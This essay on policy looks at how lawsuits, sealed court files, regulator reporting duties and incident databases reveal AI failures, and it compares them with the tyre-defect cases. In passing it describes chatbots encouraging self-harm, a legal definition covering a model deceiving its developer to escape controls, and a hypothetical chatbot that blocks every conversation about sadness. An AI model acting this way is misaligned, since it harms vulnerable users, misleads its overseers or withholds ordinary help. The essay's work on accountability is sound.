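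Reports sent to a regulator may not reach the public. In 2002 NHTSA proposed to treat complaint, property damage and warranty data as public by default. Claybrook (2005), in *NHTSA Stance on Early Warning Defect Information Subverts Public Records Law*, objected that the agency had since decided to withhold much of the data, including production numbers. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether 200 complaints concern 2,000 cars or two million. A federal appeal court later rejected the tyre makers' case for secrecy, according to Public Citizen's lawyer, quoted in Alexander Law Group's *Concealing Defective Tires That Caused Personal Injuries and Wrongful Deaths*.

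### Ways to release a finding

Someone who holds a finding, or suspects that a sealed file contains one, has several options.

| Route | Who can use it | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing clause in a protective order | The claimant, when negotiating the order | Bargaining time; perhaps later access to documents | Usually reaches only other claimants |
| Motion to unseal | A party to the case, a news organisation or a campaign group | Lawyers' fees and months of delay | The applicant must know the file exists |
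| Report to a regulator with the client's consent | The claimant and lawyer | A finding of "no defect" may weaken the suit | Cannot include documents that a court order protects |
| Professional exception for serious danger | The lawyer | Possible dispute with the client | Covers death and serious injury, not a refused loan |
| Law against concealing hazards | Anyone the law allows to challenge the secrecy | Lawyers' fees | Few places have one, and coverage varies |
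| Entry in an incident database | Anyone | Almost nothing | Contains only what is already public |

The easiest way to protect evidence that lawyers have not yet obtained is a sharing clause in the protective order, which lets them pass documents to people outside the case. Time (2001) reported that after a girl died in a 1998 Ford Explorer crash in Texas, a judge ordered Firestone to hand over complaints and testimony from earlier lawsuits and let the family's lawyer share them with lawyers in similar cases. Lawyers suing an AI company can ask for the same clause, plus permission to give the documents to named regulators. They have more bargaining power before they sign the order than after.

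News organisations can ask a judge to unseal a case file even if they were not harmed themselves. CBS and others did so in a suit by Kim Van Etten, whose son died in a 1997 Explorer crash. A document in the file showed that customers had returned more than 1,400 tyres from one Firestone factory in 1992 because of known or suspected belt separation. Similarly, the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, the faulty DNA program described earlier, stayed under a protective order until October 2017, when the judge granted a request from the news organisation ProPublica to lift it.

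Unsealing can still come very late. Goodyear made its G159 tyre from 1996 to 2003 and sold at least 40,000 that ended up on motorhomes. Owners were reporting accidents by 1999, and Goodyear later admitted in court to receiving at least 98 injury or death claims, according to Jalopnik's *How Goodyear Hid Evidence Of 'The Worst Tire Made In History'*. In 2018 an Arizona judge decided that the tyre's design, testing and claims data should be public because they revealed a substantial potential danger, according to Fortune's *Faulty Goodyear Tires May Have Caused Scores of Deaths and Injuries* (2018). NHTSA was investigating by then, and Goodyear recalled the tyre in 2022.

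In August 2001, the American Bar Association loosened its model rules so that lawyers may, but need not, reveal a client's confidences to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes further by forbidding court orders that conceal a public hazard, which it defines as something that has caused and is likely to cause injury. That definition might cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but probably not a biased tenant score.

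A government that sues has more freedom to publish. Kentucky, for example, filed an unredacted version of its complaint against Character.AI. Private claimants can help government cases by telling their state's attorney general that a suit exists, which is usually public information.

The table gives the four dates for the two tyres.

| Case | Product in use | First complaint or suit | Official confirmation or concession | Stopped or corrected |
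|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres on Explorers | 1990 | 1992, lawsuits | August 2000, Firestone's defect report | Recalls in August 2000 and October 2001 |
| Goodyear G159 | 1996 | By 1999 | 2022 | Production ended 2003; recall 2022 |

### What AI developers have to report

Under the TREAD Act, an allegation is enough to require a report, and no general AI law copies this central feature. In their advice to California on harm reporting, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers could decide which companies to cover by their number of users as well as by computing costs. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower reporting requirement for developers of the most advanced "frontier" models.

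| Rule | What triggers a report | Normal deadline | Does a lawsuit alone trigger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREAD Act rules | A claim alleging that a defect caused death or injury | Quarterly | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | 15 days | No |

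SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- a theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

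The death of one teenager after months of ordinary conversation with a chatbot would probably fit none of them. Under a rule like TREAD's, Megan Garcia's October 2024 suit against Character.AI would have been enough to require a report, and so would the Raines' suit against OpenAI. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but the same definition applies, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

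The New York and Illinois laws are similar to California's. New York's covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could catch omissions like the carmaker's 1,700 missing claims if they compare incident reports with the developer's own complaint and lawsuit files, but not if they review only written procedures.

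The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates could qualify. But under Article 73 as adopted in 2024, the duty to report depends on the provider establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Firestone could have avoided such a duty by continuing to blame its customers. The Article 73 duty will also have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

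Requiring AI developers to report claims need not produce an unmanageable number of reports. In 2000, 13 big carmakers received 12.7 million customer contacts but only 9,200 claims or lawsuits alleging injury or death, about one for every 1,400 contacts. An AI developer could report each such claim or lawsuit to a regulator individually, with the date, the model version and the alleged fault.

Operators of software that decides on loans, jobs or benefits could report every lawsuit or formal complaint that alleges an unlawful decision, because injury is the wrong trigger for reporting in these cases. They could also report how many decisions the software made, so that the regulator can calculate the rate of lawsuits and complaints. The regulator should compare a sample of the reports with the operator's files.

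A company with a very popular product would have to report many claims that turn out to be false, including some over suicides that its chatbot did not cause. A report therefore cannot count as an admission or as proof of a fault. But a regulator that received 40 similar claims about one model version would know which conversations to ask for.

### The case for confidentiality

Defenders of secrecy say it helps claimants. Lorna Schofield, a corporate lawyer who headed a bar association task force on the question, told CBS News that protective orders speed up cases and that civil courts exist to settle private disputes, not to publicise society's ills. Van Etten accepted secrecy because she had heard that her case might otherwise take six years. In Frontline's *Keith Bradsher*, the reporter said that claimants can also get larger settlements if they agree to seal documents.

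These benefits are real, but the harm falls on other people. Suppose a company adds $300,000 to a settlement in return for silence, and disclosure would have prevented two deaths. The family receives all the money and suffers none of the later harm, so it has a strong reason to accept, even if it would never knowingly choose that result. Van Etten later said of the people who died after she settled, "I felt like I killed those people." It is unfair to rely on grieving families to refuse such offers.

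Secrecy also weakens the pressure that lawsuits put on companies. Bradsher said that carmakers treated rollover settlements as a cost of doing business, easily covered by their large profits, and that publicity and regulation forced much bigger changes.

A court can protect a company's reasonable interests without hiding the fault. It can keep the settlement amount, the family's name and a manufacturing formula secret while making the test results and the number of similar claims public. Schofield worries that lawyers will pick out one sensational document for the press, which is a reason to release the surrounding records as well.

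Privacy is a stronger objection in chatbot cases than it was for tyres, because the best evidence may be other people's conversations. OpenAI has already raised users' privacy in The New York Times's copyright suit, as Cen and colleagues describe. Removing names may not be enough, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and families. Instead, an independent expert could examine a random sample of conversations under a protective order and publish only how often the fault occurred in each version of the model. The parties would have to write permission to publish these rates into the order before the expert started work.

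## Checking what complaints and lawsuits miss

Even if courts unsealed every file, the files would cover only failures that led somebody to sue. To judge what share of failures complaints or lawsuits catch, an investigator needs a second source that finds failures another way. An audit of randomly chosen decisions or a series of tests by outside researchers would do.

### Comparing two lists

Suppose researchers test welfare software and find 30 faults, 12 of which had already led to complaints. This suggests that complaints catch about 40 per cent of faults. If the complaint file contains 40 confirmed faults, there are probably about 100 in total (40 ÷ 0.4). The two lists contain 58 different faults between them, so about 42 are on neither. Epidemiologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many cases of a disease nobody has recorded.

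The estimate is sound only if faults on one list are no more likely than other faults to be on the second. If the researchers chose which systems to test by reading about complaints, the lists would overlap too much, and complaints would seem to catch more faults than they do. If the researchers had chosen at random and found only six faults in common, the estimated coverage would be 20 per cent and the estimated total 200 faults.

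The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports, is an obvious second list, but it is not independent of the courts, because lawsuits make news. It also relies on few people. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent in 84 per cent of the database's 5,866 submissions. A harm gets in only if someone can detect it and recognises it as an AI failure, a record survives and reaches someone who reports it, and the editors find the report and judge it relevant. These conditions resemble the steps in the complaint-rate formula, so slow or subtle harm to people with little money will usually be missing from both lists. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about cause and extent as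 unavoidable even for the incidents the database holds.

Companies' own reports are even less useful as a second list. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901, or 1.7 per cent. Companies have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, and one incident rarely matters to investors in a very large company, so the low figure is not a sign of widespread lawbreaking.

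### Court opinions and recorded incidents

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between lawsuits and incidents. It covers 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute, and compares their mix of subjects with that of the AI Incident Database.

| Subject | Share of recorded incidents | Share of court opinions |
|---|---|---|
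| Discrimination | 14.88% | 4.69% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26.42% | No clear counterpart |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.50% | No clear counterpart |
| Privacy | 7.69% | 9.17% |
| Intellectual property | 0.20% | 28.79% |

Discrimination seems badly under-represented in court, but the size of the gap depends on which total is used. Yu and Hutson's 22 discrimination opinions make up 4.69 per cent of the 469 opinions in their main table and 3.94 per cent of the 559 in their text. The totals probably differ because two digits were swapped in the count of opinions about the use of AI in legal proceedings, such as lawyers filing AI-written documents. The text gives 217, while the table's percentage implies 127.

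Those 217 opinions do not belong in the comparison, because they concern how lawyers work and not what AI systems did to people outside court. Without them, discrimination accounts for 6.4 per cent of the remaining 342. Another 153 opinions concern intellectual property or competition between companies, which the incident database barely records. Excluding those too leaves 189 opinions, of which 11.6 per cent concern discrimination. Chance could easily explain the difference between that and 14.88 per cent.

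Even if lawsuits had the same mix of failure types as AI failures overall, they could still miss most failures. If one in 100 discrimination failures and one in 100 privacy failures reached court, the two mixes would match, but the courts would miss 99 per cent of both. To measure coverage, someone would have to take a sample of incidents and check whether anyone had sued over each one.

The lack of a matching category for safety failures also needs careful interpretation, because incident databases sort events by the kind of harm, while courts sort them by the legal claim. A person injured by an unreliable system may therefore sue for negligence. In one such case, the claimants alleged that a railway had relied on automated track assessments instead of physical safety measures such as fencing. Yu and Hutson put the case under "harmful conduct", a heading with 38 opinions.

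Several other features of the study make lawsuits over AI look rarer than they are. The search used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so it could miss a ruling that mentions only a welfare "algorithm". It covered only written opinions from federal courts, and a suit that settles early may not produce one. GPT-5 labelled most of the opinions, although its labels agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 50.

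A court opinion may also contain no findings about the system. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 immunity barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never examined whether the recommendations caused harm. A researcher measuring coverage should count only the opinions that contain a finding about the system, which will be far fewer than those that mention it.

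### Lawsuits and reported harms in health care

Mansi and Riedl collected lawsuits from two litigation trackers and reported harms from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. Their 12 lawsuit entries cover ten suits, because two suits appear in both trackers. Nearly all the suits challenged insurers or state governments that had used software to refuse or cut care. None concerned software for diagnosing disease, although four of the 19 reported harms did. No lawsuit or reported harm involved a claim against a doctor.

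One likely reason is that patients receive a refusal when their insurer stops paying, and they can compare it with their doctor's advice. But if a program misreads their scan, they may never learn that a program was involved.

The numbers are too small to settle the matter. If four in every 19 suits concerned diagnosis, a set of ten suits would include no diagnosis suits about 9 per cent of the time. Mansi and Riedl chose their cases to illustrate the range of publicly documented problems and do not present them as representative. A better test would have doctors recheck a random sample of software-assisted diagnoses from hospital records, then count how many of the misdiagnosed patients had complained.

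### What a developer's own figures add

Sometimes a company publishes enough data for researchers to estimate how common a fault is. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations a year a US user sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

Their own estimate has three ingredients:

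1. They estimated the number of people in the United States using chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied it by 0.15 per cent, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of poor replies, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests: about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that.

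This gives 2.4 million poor replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Dividing 12 by 4 million would not give the database's coverage, because a poor reply is not an injury and the entries are mostly individual tragedies, safety tests and general warnings. But the estimate suggests that news and lawsuits reveal only the most severe cases of a much more common fault.

The estimate also separates how often the fault occurs from how many people are exposed to it. Relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Each conversation was probably getting safer, and total harm was growing because more people were using chatbots. A regulator that counted only complaints or incidents might have concluded that the chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

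The weakest assumption is that other chatbots, especially the companion apps popular with teenagers, behave like ChatGPT. OpenAI also graded its own replies. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough uncertainty in their figures, the probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell was only 59 per cent. Regulators could require every large chatbot company to publish the same two figures, how often the topic comes up and how often the reply is poor, and could check a sample.

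### Who reveals a failure first

No study seems to have counted AI incidents by who first revealed them, such as journalists, researchers, employees, complainants or lawyers. The AI Incident Database does not directly provide this count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the database's main fields, which include the developer, the operator, the people harmed and the author of each news report, but not the person who found the fault.

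*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to checking what complaints and lawsuits miss in government systems. It identifies 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and records every factor that influenced each decision. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19.

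These figures give governments' reasons for ending their use of the systems, but don't show who noticed the problem. An official's doubts may have started with a complaint, and 18 of the 61 decisions were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) is another starting point. It studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, treated "discovery" as the first phase of each, and published the annotated cases. A researcher could go through those cases and record who made each discovery.

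Research on corporate fraud offers a model for doing this. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each and credited whoever started the chain of events that exposed it, even if the press credited someone else. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, although the media had called Sherron Watkins, an employee, the whistleblower. The table covers the 152 frauds that someone other than the company's own management or board revealed.

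| Who first revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Claimants' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Dyck and colleagues drew their sample from shareholder lawsuits, so every fraud in it led to a suit, yet lawyers were the first to reveal only 3 per cent of them. Law firms usually sued after bad news had already lowered the share price. Someone with only the court records might have concluded that lawsuits had uncovered all the frauds, and someone counting AI failures from court records could make the same mistake.

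Access to information and a reason to speak both made detection more likely. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, an employee who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after a new professional standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, though the Enron and WorldCom scandals may also have made them more careful. However, among employees who gave their names when they reported fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

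The results should carry over best to AI failures that someone inside the company already knows about, because employees can reveal these earlier than complaints or lawsuits would. Employees cannot report faults that nobody inside has noticed, so affected people probably matter more for detecting those. The fraud figures also leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

### Failures that rarely produce a complaint

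Some failures will stay hidden however good the complaint form is, because nobody is in a position to use it. The most familiar kind is a small harm to each of many people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. A regulator could find the pattern by comparing refusal rates between postcodes.

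Some victims, such as the women to whom Facebook did not show adverts for mechanics' jobs, cannot know they were harmed. Outside testing revealed that problem, and the same method would work for any system that accepts test cases from the public.

Near misses seldom reach a court because nobody was hurt. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court compared them to a reckless driver who swerves near a woman's car without hitting it, which would normally be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". But hospital software that recommends ten times the right dose has the same fault whether or not a nurse notices. Hospitals can find such faults by recording every recommendation that staff override and why.

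Other faults are visible only in a developer's own tests. ChatGPT users could see whether a reply was bad, but only OpenAI could measure how the proportion of bad replies changed from one model to the next. If a developer finds a fault and fixes it before release, outsiders may never hear of it, and competitors may repeat the mistake. Auditors with access to test results could describe the fault to other developers without naming the company.

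Finally, the law may not recognise the harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. The outlets might have grounds for a competition complaint, but readers who lost a source of independent news almost certainly have no claim. Similarly, the equal-protection guarantee in the US Constitution generally requires proof of intent to discriminate, so someone treated unfairly by a public body's software may lose their case if nobody meant it to be biased. Researchers, journalists and parliamentary inquiries are better placed to investigate such harms, because they do not need a claimant.

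### The case against private suits

Making it easier to sue would reveal more failures, but it would also bring weak cases. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the US think tank the Progressive Policy Institute, oppose letting private lawyers enforce new AI rules. They worry most about laws that set a fixed payment for each breach, whether or not it hurt anyone. Under a US law on unwanted calls and texts, a person can claim up to $1,500 per message, and lawyers filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, up 67 per cent in a year. One woman sued more than 600 hotels she did not intend to stay at, over their websites' compliance with disability law.

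Fixed payments can make it sensible to settle a weak claim. If a company sent 100,000 texts, it could owe $150 million. With only a 5 per cent chance of losing, its expected loss is $7.5 million, so paying $3 million to end the case is cheaper. A settlement like this is almost no evidence of whether the company did anything wrong.

Fear of lawsuits can also make companies design their products defensively. A chatbot company might block every conversation about sadness because that is easier to defend than a careful reply. Worse for detection, a company may stop looking for faults so that it has no damaging records to hand over. Idaho's lawyers advised the state to do this while its home-care case continued.

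Goldberg and Hansen argue that public enforcers are better at telling honest errors from wrongdoing. An attorney general can establish whether the developer, the operator or the user caused a problem, give a company that was not at fault time to fix it, and fine only bad actors. A lawyer who earns a share of the penalties has little reason to be as restrained.

The argument is strongest against suits by people who suffered no harm, but few of the lawsuits described in earlier sections are like that. Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue, and cite the case against Workday as an example of a discrimination claim that existing law allows. Federal courts already require a concrete injury, although many state courts do not. The growth in suits over calls and texts does not show how many were weak, because the number of unlawful messages may have grown too.

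The fraud study gives better evidence on weak suits. Dyck and colleagues started with 501 shareholder suits against large US companies and kept 216 after removing dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and several types of case outside their subject. So at least 43 per cent looked serious. The true share of sound suits could be higher, since a judge may dismiss a valid claim that the claimant cannot prove. It could also be lower, since some companies pay more than $3 million to settle a weak one. In an earlier version of the study, from 2007, they found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. Those rewards go to people who bring inside information, which is a good reason to design any AI reward in the same way.

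Public enforcers often lack information. The SEC was the first to reveal only 7 per cent of the frauds, more than claimants' lawyers but far fewer than employees. Public bodies were the claimants in 21 of the 342 federal opinions on AI disputes outside legal proceedings, while individuals were the claimants in 150. Some public cases end without a written opinion and so aren't counted, but if private suits disappeared, public enforcers would still have to do much more work to replace them.

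Solow-Niederman sees lawsuits and public regulation as complementary. Courts may be the only practical forum when legislators are deadlocked, and lawsuits can put a problem on the political agenda. But a judge has to decide on the facts of one dispute, which may not be typical, and can do little about harm to society as a whole.

A legislature could keep much of the benefit at a lower cost by letting anyone ask a court to order a test of a system or the correction of a proven fault, while allowing only people who had suffered harm to claim damages. Lawyers would then have no reason to bring thousands of claims over trivial breaches. Campaign groups could still bring cases when the people harmed don't know it, and the company could avoid most of the expense by publishing its own test results.
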